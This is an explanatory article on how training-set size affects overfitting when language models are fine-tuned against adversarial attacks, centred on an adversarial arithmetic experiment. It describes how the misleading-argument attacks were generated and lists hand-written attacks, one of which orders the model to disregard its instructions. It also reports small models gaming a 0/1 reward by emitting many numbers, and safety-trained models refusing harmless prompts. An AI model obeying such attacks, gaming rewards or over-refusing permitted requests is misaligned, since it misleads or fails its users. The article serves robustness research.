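# Training dataset size and overfitting in adversarial fine-tuning

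## Adversarial fine-tuning and how overfitting is measured

Adversarial fine-tuning further trains an already trained machine-learning model on inputs built to make it fail, with the correct behaviour as the target. It aims for robustness, meaning that the model keeps behaving correctly when an attacker chooses the input. Developers of language models use it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that lead a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and against other attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, reports that attackers consistently find new attacks that work on state-of-the-art models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training against diverse attacks "a standard but flawed defense".

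Any set of training attacks is a sample of the attacks that exist. A model overfits when it adjusts to peculiarities of that sample, so that its score on the sample overstates how well it performs elsewhere. In *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023), Freeman, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that accuracy on new attacks of the same kind barely depended on the size of the training set, while other measurements tended to deteriorate earlier in training on the smaller sets. These results complicate the usual expectation that a larger sample reduces overfitting. Interpreting them requires knowing precisely what the training minimises and where each score comes from.

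### Adversarial inputs and the training loop

An adversarial input is one constructed so that a model gets it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known image example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted each pixel value in a picture of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store, choosing the direction of each shift to increase the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong its output is. As OpenAI recounts, the classifier then classified the altered picture as a gibbon with high confidence, although a person could not see the difference.

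Attacks on language models can be written in readable text. Freeman and colleagues inserted misleading arguments into simple addition problems. One argument starts with the correct sum, 2 + 2 = 4, then uses the step "set 4 equal to 5" to conclude that the answer is 5. When this text came before the question, a language model answered that 2 + 2 = 5.

In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which the model fails, then adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives the right answer on those inputs. They may repeat these two steps many times. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits, and its error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In two control runs, they trained on images with random noise of comparable size instead, and the error rate on attacked images stayed at 86.2% and 90.4%, which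 shows that the search for damaging changes mattered.

A model's error rate on attacked inputs, like the error rates above, is its robust error, and the share of those inputs it gets right is its robust accuracy. Research on language models more often reports the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the model misbehaves, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

### What the training minimises

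Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the two steps as a single objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its correct answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $L$ the loss. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss on one input. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages these worst-case losses over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of inputs the model may receive. The outer minimum is the training, which looks for the weights that make this average as small as possible.

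If that average came close to zero, practically no attack within the allowed set would succeed. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by taking repeated small steps that increase the loss and moving back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. The model then trains on the worst change the search found, which may not be the worst in that set.

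Nor can anyone average over every possible input. Developers have a finite training set of $n$ examples and minimise

$$R_{\text{emp}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta,\, y_i).$$

This quantity is the empirical robust risk, and the average over the whole distribution is the population robust risk. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to separate two sources of failure in language models: a training set that represents the possible prompts poorly, and a search that misses the worst change to a given prompt. Adding examples can reduce the first source of failure but does not strengthen the search.

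The generalisation gap is the difference between performance on the training examples and performance on new examples from the same source. It estimates the difference between empirical risk and population risk, but only for the population that the source represents. If one program generated all the attacks, testing on new attacks from that program does not measure performance on attacks that people write by hand.

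For language models, the changes are usually edits to text rather than small shifts in numbers. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) defines $x$ as a harmful request, which the attacker may rephrase or append text to. The aim is to minimise the probability that the model complies. In adversarial arithmetic, the corresponding failure is a wrong sum.

### Fine-tuning, rewards and the supply of attacks

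A classifier trained adversarially from scratch starts from random weights and learns its task and robustness together. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many abilities, so the model has less to learn. For example, a language model can add 2 and 2 before anyone trains it to ignore a false argument. But a fine-tuned model also has more abilities to lose, because any change to the weights can disrupt those that the training set doesn't cover.

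Developers can specify the right behaviour in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they write the desired output and raise its probability word by word. Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe this as the typical choice in adversarial training of language models, where the desired output for each attacked prompt is a prescribed refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

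Freeman and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move these probabilities far from their values when the model produced the outputs.

The attacks may be fixed before training or regenerated during it. Freeman and colleagues collected a fixed set and then trained on it, while Goodfellow and colleagues regenerated theirs throughout training to "continually update our supply of adversarial examples" against the current version of the model. "Dataset size" means the total number of attacks used in training when the attacks are fixed, but the number of underlying inputs when they are regenerated, because each input can yield a different attack every time it is used.

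*Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports early attempts to train a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. Training on a stored bank of attacks taught the defence to block those attacks but not new ones. The success rate of new attacks fell as low as 28%, then rose again. Later, running a faster attacker inside the training loop made the same type of attack fail on most test items.

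Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, compared training against a fixed set of attacks with training against an attacker that keeps adapting. Against the fixed set, their model quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness during training, which they attribute to overfitting because the performance did not carry over to outside benchmarks. Their figures show that training on fixed attacks still helped with prompts of a new form, though much less than it did during training. On adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak, the attack success rate was 74.2% for the original model, 51.4% after training on fixed attacks and 27.2% after training against the adapting attacker.

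Regeneration also has limits, since an adaptive attacker may still explore only one style of attack. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) doubt that the process necessarily produces a robust model, since it might only protect against one kind of adversary that is easy to discover.

### Four places to measure

The score on the training attacks measures how closely the model fits that sample. Training aims for a high score, which is not in itself overfitting. The other scores are compared with this one.

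Developers measure held-out validation accuracy on attacks that come from the same source as the training attacks but were kept out of training. Overfitting appears as a widening generalisation gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy. The gap can widen harmlessly if held-out accuracy stays level while training accuracy rises, but a drop in held-out accuracy is harmful. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) documented the harmful case in image classifiers. It is called robust overfitting, and it occurs when robust accuracy falls on new data while still rising on the training data. Held-out attacks can fail to reveal some overfitting because they share patterns with the training attacks, so a model that has only learned to recognise a stock phrase in the training attacks will also pass this test.

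Unseen attacks, whose kind, wording or position is absent from the training set, can expose that shortcut. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) built such a test for a model that chooses among listed options. They sorted attacks into families, fine-tuned the model on some families and tested it on the rest. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same number of unaltered examples, to separate the effect of the attacks from that of additional training. New families of inserted sentences succeeded 33% of the time against the control and 3% against the model trained on attacks. For edits to individual characters, the success rate was 25% against the control and 20% against the trained model. Unseen attacks thus vary in how much they differ from the training set, and a single average over all of them would have hidden this contrast.

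Hu and colleagues found an even sharper split between attacks in Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, after an established form of adversarial training. The success rate of an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt fell from 99% to zero. Prompts generated by a different type of language model still succeeded 88% of the time, down from 98%. Results from the end of training do not show when this weakness arose. The training set may have lacked coverage of such prompts from the start, in which case their success rate would have stayed high throughout. If the model had instead overfit during training, its resistance to unseen attacks would have improved at first, then stalled or declined while its resistance to familiar attacks kept improving.

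The last measurements use tasks that involve no attack, such as copying text, answering general-knowledge questions or responding to harmless requests. A change on these tasks is a side effect, meaning that the training altered behaviour it was not meant to alter. In the same Llama model, accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.7%, but compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell from 66.0% to 46.4%. The exam alone would not have revealed this over-refusal, so Akhondzadeh and colleagues measure robustness, general capability and the refusal of benign requests separately.

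A drop in performance on unrelated tasks is harder to interpret than a gap between performance on training and held-out attacks. A model may refuse more because it has fitted the particular training attacks too closely, or because training rewarded caution regardless of the sample. Varying the number of training attacks helps distinguish these causes. If the drop comes later in training with a larger set, the limited sample probably contributes to it. Researchers therefore track scores on unrelated tasks during training as diagnostics. Here, "diagnostics" means all measurements other than held-out validation accuracy on the trained task.

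### Two senses of a flat validation result

"Validation accuracy was flat" can mean that accuracy stopped rising as the number of updates grew within a single training run, or that separate runs on small and large training sets ended with about the same accuracy. An update is one change of the weights, computed from one batch of examples.

A curve that flattens over training time does not imply that dataset size has no effect, or vice versa. If a model trained on 500 attacks levelled off at 70% and one trained on 30,000 levelled off at 90%, dataset size would matter a good deal even though both curves had flattened. If both models instead followed the same curve and were still improving when training stopped, dataset size would have made no difference so far, but the curves might separate in a longer run.

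The choice of inputs in the validation set also matters. In one of Goodfellow and colleagues' runs, error on ordinary validation images became very flat over time, but error on attacked validation images did not. They used error on the attacked images for early stopping, which means keeping the model from an earlier point in training, chosen by some measurement. Error on the ordinary images alone would have given them little reason to prefer one stopping point over another.

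Freeman and colleagues' central finding comes from comparing dataset sizes on attacked inputs. In the run they plotted, on 2,000 attacks, validation accuracy kept rising after about 500 updates, but more slowly.

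## The adversarial arithmetic experiment with four dataset sizes

Freeman and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023, when GPT-4 and Claude 2 were among the strongest language models. They chose arithmetic because a sum has one correct answer that anyone can check, whereas people may disagree about whether a reply to a delicate request is harmful. The misleading text before the sum can still be anything written in English. The sums involved two numbers between 1 and 10, so a wrong answer was almost certainly caused by the misleading text, not the difficulty of the problem.

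### Generating the attacks

The researchers used two language models, an attacker and a target. They gave the attacker an addition problem with a gap in the middle and a false conclusion at the end, such as "Thus, 2 + 2 = 5". They then asked it what text belonged in the gap, so it worked backwards from a wrong answer to an argument for it.

They then put this argument into the same problem, removed the false conclusion and let the target complete the line "Thus, 2 + 2 =". If the target gave the intended wrong answer, they kept the argument. Otherwise they discarded it and asked for another. They call this procedure prompt inversion rejection sampling, and every attack it collects has worked on the target at least once.

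The attacker's instructions came from four templates. One called for step-by-step reasoning that an expert would find plausible. Two called for creative arguments that drew on science, mathematics and logic. The later of the two, "creative v2", added literature and allowed lyrical writing. The last template contained two samples of sophistry and called for similar text that was long and wordy and used terms such as "syllogistic".

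The resulting attacks varied in quality. One is set in an alien world that counts in base 16, where 9 + 2 supposedly equals 19, but this is wrong in base 16 too. Another is a proof that 9 + 5 = 18 with that equation as an axiom. A third is only an assertion that two apples and eight bananas make thirteen fruits.

These attacks were crude, but they worked on every model the researchers tried. The researchers ran 1,000 attacks from each template against models of different sizes in Google's PaLM 2 family and saw no sign that larger models resisted better. Attacks that aimed at a larger error usually succeeded more often, though the pattern was noisy. Steering a model to one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as causing any error at all. Attacks also transferred between companies' models. Those written by GPT-4 were the most effective, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant.

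### Training with a reward of 0 or 1

Most of the training experiments targeted PaLM2-S*, a variant of one of the smaller PaLM 2 models. The researchers trained it using PPO with a reward of 1 if the correct answer appeared in the model's output and 0 if it did not.

A model can exploit this reward by writing many numbers, one of which is likely to be correct. Models below a certain size did this, producing long strings of numbers mixed with unintelligible text. After around 1,000 updates, PaLM2-S* instead learned to output only the correct answer in the vast majority of cases. The reward did not depend on whether the model could still copy text, hold a conversation or answer questions about films, so the researchers had to measure these abilities separately.

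### The effect of dataset size

To study dataset size, Freeman and colleagues sampled 50,000 unique attacks and built training sets of 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 30,000. They trained PaLM2-S* on each set for 2,000 updates, using the same algorithm and settings. The smaller sets had less variety, and because every run had the same number of updates, their attacks were also repeated more often. On average, each attack in the set of 500 appeared in training 60 times as often as each attack in the set of 30,000.

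Held-out validation accuracy "did not change appreciably" as the training set grew. Training on 500 examples protected against new attacks from the same generator about as well as training on 30,000, possibly because the task is narrow.

The diagnostics tended to deteriorate earlier in training on the smaller datasets. In the one example the researchers give with numbers, accuracy on a copying task dropped after about 1,000 updates on the 2,000-attack set and after about 1,500 on the 30,000-attack set. Fifteen times as many attacks therefore delayed the drop by about 500 updates but did not prevent it. The researchers report no timing for the sets of 500 and 8,000 attacks, and two data points are too few to show whether the delay grows steadily with dataset size or levels off.

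### Copying digits, letters and equations

In the copying task, the prompt contained two, four or eight examples of a string followed by its copy, then a new string for the model to repeat. Some strings were 2 to 16 random digits or characters. Others were short equations, some true (2 + 2 = 4) and some false (2 + 2 = 5).

With four or eight examples, accuracy typically stayed near 100% well into training, but with only two it fell sharply after about 1,000 updates. This suggests that the model could still copy but needed more evidence that the prompt required copying.

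Copying accuracy fell much further on equations than on random characters, and it fell on both true and false equations. If the model had only learned to correct bad arithmetic, it would have miscopied 2 + 2 = 5 but still copied 2 + 2 = 4 correctly. The training must have disrupted something broader, perhaps the model's response to anything that looks like a sum.

Copying collapsed while validation accuracy was still rising slowly. A developer who waited for validation accuracy to peak would have kept a model that had already lost much of its ability to copy from two examples. Freeman and colleagues therefore recommend the copying tasks as relatively good criteria for early stopping.

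### Randomly worded sums

The next diagnostic tested whether the model still recognised a request for a sum in unfamiliar wording. The researchers had a language model write many ways of posing an addition problem, then filtered out those that did not mean the same thing. Some of the remaining versions are direct questions, such as "What is the sum of {x} and {y}?", where the braces mark places for numbers. Others are only statements, such as "{x} plus {y} is equal to Z". The researchers tested every version both as written and with an added line requesting the answer.

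Early in training, the model sometimes responded to a problem by writing more problems. It then improved, including on sums of two- and three-digit numbers, although the training attacks contained only one-digit sums.

After about 1,000 updates, accuracy on the two versions diverged. When the prompt explicitly asked for an answer, accuracy continued to follow accuracy on the training task fairly closely. Without that line, accuracy had peaked at a lower level and now declined. The model could still add, since the sums were the same in both versions, but it had become worse at treating an ambiguous prompt as a request for an answer, even though it had been improving at this a few hundred updates earlier.

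### Word problems

The researchers tested the model's arithmetic in ordinary prose by generating stories of 5 to 15 sentences and inserting counts of objects into the sentences. In one story, a man misses his bag "with its 19 buttons" and later enters a coffee shop with 39 tables, and the model has to add the number of buttons to the number of tables. The researchers varied the number of digits, the distance between the two relevant sentences and whether the other sentences also contained numbers.

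Problems with irrelevant numbers or widely separated sentences were typically harder, but accuracy on all types stayed largely flat during training, apart from some decline after many thousands of updates. Most other measurements had also worsened by then, and the researchers suspect "catastrophic overfitting". The runs in the size study ended at 2,000 updates, probably too early to reach this decline.

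A developer worried about damage to arithmetic might well have chosen word problems as the main check, but scores on them would have shown no sign of trouble at the point where copying collapsed.

### General language tasks

The researchers also tracked several tasks from BIG-bench, a large public collection of language-model tests. Scores on most tasks fell modestly or levelled off. They fell substantially on two tasks, one in which the model must identify a film from a row of emoji and another with questions that require several unstated steps of reasoning.

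The substantial declines were in BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. These scores can fall because answers are wrong or because they are short. The training rewarded outputting a bare number, so these side effects may partly reflect a change of style.

### Hand-written attacks

All the attacks in training came from a language model, so the researchers wrote five more by hand to see whether resistance extended to unseen attacks:

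- **Philosophize** argues that a number is not a fixed concept and can take any value, then assigns the two numbers to an apple and an orange and reaches a wrong total.
- **Long algebra** works through many lines of rearrangement and slips the error in along the way.
- **Context overload** repeats the false result many times before the question.
- **Tool authority** displays a short computer program for addition that secretly adds the error, followed by its supposed output.
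- **Ignore instructions** orders the model to disregard its instructions and output the wrong number.

The researchers tested each attack on 100 random combinations of two numbers and an intended error. For the trained models, they used the versions saved after 800 updates, a point they chose with the help of the other diagnostics to avoid overfitting. The results for these models therefore come from before the copying crash.

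All five attacks almost always succeeded against the untrained model. Training reduced the success of every attack except philosophize, which is a variant of the sophistry template. The models in this test had trained on attacks from creative v2. They became more resistant to algebra, program code and direct commands, even though the training template did not call for any of these, but not to another kind of misleading verbal argument.

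For context overload, the researchers also measured how the number of copies of the false equation in the prompt changed each model's preference between the right and wrong answers. The untrained model preferred the wrong answer at once, while the trained models preferred the right one until the prompt contained thousands of copies.

Small changes in wording had large and inconsistent effects. The researchers trained one model on prompts that ended with "Thus, Z =" and another on prompts that ended with the sum itself, as in "Thus, 2 + 2 =", then tested both models with both endings. For the model trained on the sum ending, switching to "Thus, Z =" made the philosophize attack more successful but stopped the context overload attack from working. Memorisation of the training ending alone would not explain this, because the unfamiliar ending should then always have made attacks more successful.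 Freeman and colleagues found it hard to draw a clear conclusion, but they think resistance to such word-level changes probably requires a much richer distribution of training attacks.

The paper does not report how successful the hand-written attacks were at each dataset size, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on 30,000 attacks protects a model against new kinds of attack better than training on 500 does. For a deployed model, that protection matters more than accuracy on further attacks from the same generator.

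Another defence needed no training on attacks. The researchers asked the larger PaLM 2-L to revise a model's answer using a short list of rules, including one to defer to its own knowledge when a detail contradicted that knowledge. With this revision step, a PaLM 2-S that had not been trained on attacks performed almost as well as the one that had. The same step made the trained model worse, and the researchers list the reason among their open questions.

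### The share of misleading examples

A separate study kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied the share in which the attacker had argued for a wrong answer rather than the correct one. The researchers trained PaLM2-S* on each mixture for 4,000 updates.

The researchers tested each model on two validation sets. One had the same mixture of arguments as the training set. The other contained only misleading arguments, which they had generated independently with a different prompt. The second set was necessary because a model can do well on a mixture without resisting misleading arguments at all. If a tenth of the arguments are misleading, a model that follows every argument scores 90% on the mixture and 0% on the misleading arguments alone.

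The model learned to resist misleading examples only much later when their share of the training set was below a critical level. Validation accuracy was similar across mixtures above that level. Models trained with a low share also did worse on the independently generated attacks, but training improved robustness even when misleading arguments made up only a small fraction of the set.

The dataset's composition could therefore matter even though its size did not. A low share of misleading arguments reduces the number of distinct ones in the dataset. It also puts fewer of them in each update, so most of the reward comes from examples that the model already gets right. The study changed both at once. The size study suggests that the second effect matters more, since only 500 attacks were enough there, although it does not report what share of those 500 was misleading.

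### Sensitivity to training settings

Before the main experiments, the researchers compared about 15 combinations of PPO settings. They varied the learning rate (which controls how far each update moves the weights), the warm-up (the initial period when the learning rate gradually rises), the decay rate, and a term that encourages varied outputs. They chose a learning rate of 0.0001, a warm-up of 300 updates, and zero for the last two.

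Many combinations were roughly equivalent, but none was best on every measurement, and different measurements peaked at different points in training. At a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the chosen value, accuracy on the word problems collapsed to between 0% and 3%. With another combination, the model answered every problem in one set of word problems correctly but scored only 6% to 8% on two sets of mostly misleading chain-of-thought arguments. Among the combinations that did not collapse, accuracy on one set of randomly worded sums ranged from 9% to 98%.

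These differences are far larger than any effect of dataset size that Freeman and colleagues report. The researchers used only one combination for the size study, so the 500-update delay may be specific to it. For example, a lower learning rate might shift the drop in copying by more than 500 updates without any additional attacks.

### Limits of the size result

The original publication reports the entire result on dataset size in a few sentences. Two of them state the main findings, and a third gives the example of the 500-update delay. No plot compares the four runs, and no table lists their accuracies, so readers cannot check how large a difference the researchers would have considered appreciable.

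The paper also doesn't give the number of held-out attacks. If there were 100 and the true accuracy was 95%, chance alone would typically move each score by about 2 percentage points, which could easily hide a small benefit from more data. An increase in accuracy from 94% to 97% would also halve the number of successful attacks, which a developer might care about even if the two curves look alike.

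They also do not say whether they repeated the runs. Reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed alone, because the model trains on outputs it samples itself. If each size had only one run, some of the 500-update delay could be due to chance. Several diagnostics show the same tendency, which makes pure chance less likely, but they came from the same few runs, so any chance variation in those runs would have affected them all.

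The batch size is also missing, so one has to assume a value to calculate how many passes the model had made through the training set when the drop occurred.

The attacks were also narrow. The fine-tuning examples that the researchers print all come from creative v2, and two numbers between 1 and 10 allow only 100 ordered pairs. More attacks of this kind add new wordings of similar arguments about the same sums. The researchers studied dataset size on only one model, PaLM2-S*, and list the influence of model size among the questions they could not answer.

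### Later experiments

No one appears to have published a replication of the dataset-size result between 2024 and 2026. An exact replication would be difficult outside Google because the experiment used an internal PPO implementation and a model whose weights are not public. Later work has revisited individual parts of the design.

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) ran the closest test of the same weakness in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They inserted adversarial text into addition and multiplication problems for o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before they answer. The attacker tried to make the models output the correct answer plus 1, the correct answer times 7, or 42. One attack filled the prompt with examples of the desired error, much like context overload. At a fixed strength, this attack's success rate tended towards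 zero as the models spent more computation on reasoning, although in some cases it rose at first.

Zaremba and colleagues did no adversarial training for these tasks, so they had no training set size to vary. Their result still shows that longer reasoning can make a model more resistant to misleading arithmetic, without the side effects of further training. PaLM2-S*, by contrast, had to complete a line such as "Thus, 2 + 2 =" directly.

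Model size also mattered more in a later study than it had within the PaLM 2 family. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a solution to a school mathematics problem, with one equation changed so that its result was wrong. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy, but the loss fell steeply with model size. When they left the correct equation in place and added that the problem's author believed a false one, small models lost only about 10%, and size helped less. Larger models may have had a clearer advantage than in 2023 because they had to continue a flawed solution, while the 2023 models had to resist an argument selected because it worked.

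*Learning from Less* (2026) is the closest later counterpart to the size study, though it involves no attacks. It reports reinforcement learning on small sets of ordinary reasoning problems, with 300 updates for every run. On easy problems, training on 100 examples was severely unstable. Training on 200 and 500 examples was stable, but the final reward was 0.90 with 200 examples and only 0.68 with 500. Training on 100 problems of mixed difficulty was stable, which suggests that variety can partly replace quantity.

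In this experiment, training on more data for the same number of updates gave worse performance on the trained task. *Learning from Less* suggests that larger sets may need proportionally more updates. The 2023 runs were almost seven times as long, so their larger sets may have had enough updates to match the smaller ones, although those sets were also far larger than the ones here.

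## Why held-out validation accuracy can stay flat

In the adversarial arithmetic experiment, held-out accuracy was about the same after training on 500 attacks as after training on 30,000. There are at least four possible reasons, and several could be true at once. The held-out attacks may resemble the training attacks so closely that a few hundred examples cover them. The training may only bring out an ability the model already had, which takes little data. Accuracy counts only right and wrong answers, so the model's confidence can change without affecting it. The validation set may also have been too small to show a difference. Freeman and colleagues tested none of these explanations, so applying any of them to their result is an inference.

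### Held-out attacks from the same generator

The same procedure generated the training and validation attacks. The researchers removed duplicates, but close variants can remain across the two sets. Some of the ten or so attacks they print resemble each other. One puts the sum in base 16 and another in base 13, two rely on a wrong count of fruit, and two open with a statement that an argument for the wrong total will follow.

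If new attacks mostly repeat old patterns, even a small training set can have high coverage, meaning that it represents most of the range of possible attacks. Suppose that each attack follows one pattern, that pattern $k$ occurs with probability $p_k$, and that a model resists a pattern once it has trained on a single example of it. The expected share of new attacks whose pattern is missing from a training set of $n$ attacks is then

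$$U(n)=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n.$$

If there were 50 equally common attack patterns, a training set of 500 attacks would cover all but 0.004% of new attacks, so another 29,500 would add almost nothing. But if 5% of attacks came from 1,000 equally rare patterns, a set of 500 would fail to cover about 4.9% of new attacks, and a set of 30,000 about 1.1%. The larger set would raise held-out accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

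If this explanation is right, scores should be lower on attacks from other sources, and two studies of attack detectors found that they were. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tests a classifier that flags prompt injections. Accuracy was 100% in every run when the test examples were a random 10% of the data. In that split, 70.1% of the test examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example. Accuracy was 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types absent from training.

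*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a similar problem across 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Its classifiers recognise attacks from a language model's internal activity. They scored 8.0 to 16.5 points of AUC higher on held-out examples from the training datasets than on a dataset entirely absent from training. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features were shortcuts that depended on the dataset.

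These studies don't show that 500 attacks are enough to cover a generator, and detecting an attack is a different task from resisting it.

Some of the 2023 results suggest that the models learned more than the patterns of one generator. Freeman and colleagues compared 15 combinations of training settings and tested the models on several sets of generated arguments that they describe as unseen in training. Ten of the combinations led to at least 85% accuracy on every set. But these arguments also came from a language model given similar instructions, so they may share patterns with the training attacks. The hand-written attacks were a stricter test, and the philosophical one still worked on the trained models.

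### An ability the model already has

PaLM2-S* could add small numbers before the training, so it only had to learn to give the sum despite the misleading text. Changing when a model uses an ability may take far fewer examples than teaching it the ability. If so, even tiny training sets should work, and the improvement should extend to problems unlike the training examples. More data should matter mainly when the model lacks the ability.

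Two of the 2023 results fit this account. Training on one-digit sums also improved the model's answers to two- and three-digit sums, and a revision step with written rules made an untrained model almost as robust as a trained one. But the smallest training set had 500 attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how few attacks would have been enough.

### Reinforcement learning with one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem. As in the arithmetic experiment, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In each training step, the model made 1,024 attempts at the problem and was then updated eight times.

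One of the problems asks what wind speed would produce a given pressure on a sail. The dataset treats 12.8 as correct, but the correct value to one decimal place is 12.7. The model could almost solve the problem before training, with 57.8% of its attempts ending in 12.7 and 6.3% in 12.8.

Training on the best single problem, which was about geometry, raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, also raised it to 73.6%. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the scores were 35.7% for the single problem and 35.9% for the full set. With PPO, the method used in the 2023 experiment, the gap was slightly larger, at 33.8% for the sail problem and 35.4% for the full set.

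Wang and colleagues found their best problems by training on all 1,209 and looking for those on which accuracy varied most, so the selection needed the larger set. But the choice was not critical, since training on just one problem raised MATH500 accuracy by at least 28 points for 12 of the 14 problems they tried. The two weakest were a problem with a wrong answer in the dataset and one too hard for the model.

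Accuracy on the single training problem approached 100% before step 100, but test accuracy kept rising. With the sail problem, the six-benchmark average gained another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the geometry problem, it gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

The model did eventually overfit. By step 1,860, its answers to the sail problem, its training example, mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages. Its answers to test problems still read normally, and its MATH500 accuracy was 74%, so a developer who checked only the test results would have missed the overfitting.

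In the run on 1,209 problems, by contrast, training accuracy had still not levelled off after 2,000 steps, but test performance stopped improving significantly after about 1,000 steps and began to fall before training accuracy converged. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, an unrelated set of school science questions, fell from 48.0% to 42.2% after training on all 1,209 problems but rose to 55.8% after training on the geometry problem alone.

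Training still had an effect once nearly every attempt was correct, even though equal rewards give the model nothing to learn from. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a term in the training objective that encourages varied outputs. This term causes occasional mistakes, which make the rewards differ again. Without it, test performance improved little after step 150. Freeman and colleagues set the corresponding term to zero, so there is less reason to expect late improvement in their runs.

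Much of the gain came from the model learning to present its final answer in the required format, which it had often failed to do before training. When Wang and colleagues trained it on the sail problem and rewarded any answer in that format, right or wrong, MATH500 accuracy rose to 65.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it to 72.8%, so format alone could account for about four fifths of the improvement. The result still fits the idea that training brought out an existing ability, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning.

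Dataset size mattered more for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from another model's long worked solutions. Its performance declined after about 100 steps with one example, but kept improving for longer with 4 or 16. The 2023 diagnostics also tended to deteriorate earlier with less data. Wang and colleagues' experiments show that one example can be enough for reinforcement learning to work, but they don't show that it would make a model robust, because none of them involved attacks.

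### Ten safety examples instead of a thousand

In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison closer to safety training. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model that reasons before it answers, on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, then repeated the training with only 10 examples from each.

The table shows the average share of safe responses on three benchmarks of harmful requests and jailbreaks, and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse.

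| Training data | Examples | Safe responses | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3% | 100.0% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |

Ten examples produced most of the improvement in every case. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model already had the relevant safety knowledge and that a few examples activated it. But the scores after training on 10 and 1,000 examples are nearly equal only for STAR-1. With DirectRefusal, the share of unsafe responses fell from 10.7% after 10 examples to 0.5% after 1,000.

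Over-refusal was severe after training on 10 examples. With STAR-1 and R1-ACT, it was much worse than after training on the full dataset. With DirectRefusal, the model refused about half of the harmless prompts at both dataset sizes, so a larger dataset alone does not prevent over-refusal.

In R1-ACT, the 10 examples were all harmful requests, while the full dataset also taught the model to recognise harmless ones. The extra examples may have helped because they included a different kind of request, not because there were more of them. For STAR-1, a developer who checked only safety scores would have found the two training sets equally good, even though one led to far more refusals of harmless prompts.

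### Changes in confidence that accuracy does not show

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives. The loss also depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. For one attack, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that probability, so a confident mistake produces a very large loss.

Suppose a model always outputs its most likely answer and resists 19 of 20 held-out attacks. The table shows three possible states of this model.

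| State of the model | $p$ on the 19 resisted attacks | $p$ on the successful attack | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 0.90 | 0.20 | 95% | 0.18 |
| Later, overconfident | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 95% | 0.47 |
| Later, less certain | 0.60 | 0.20 | 95% | 0.57 |

The loss more than doubles in both later states, but accuracy stays at 95%. The less certain model may also be easier to attack, since a slightly more persuasive argument could make a wrong answer more probable than the correct one. If the developer sampled answers according to their probabilities, accuracy would fall too, so this problem is most serious when the model always gives its top answer.

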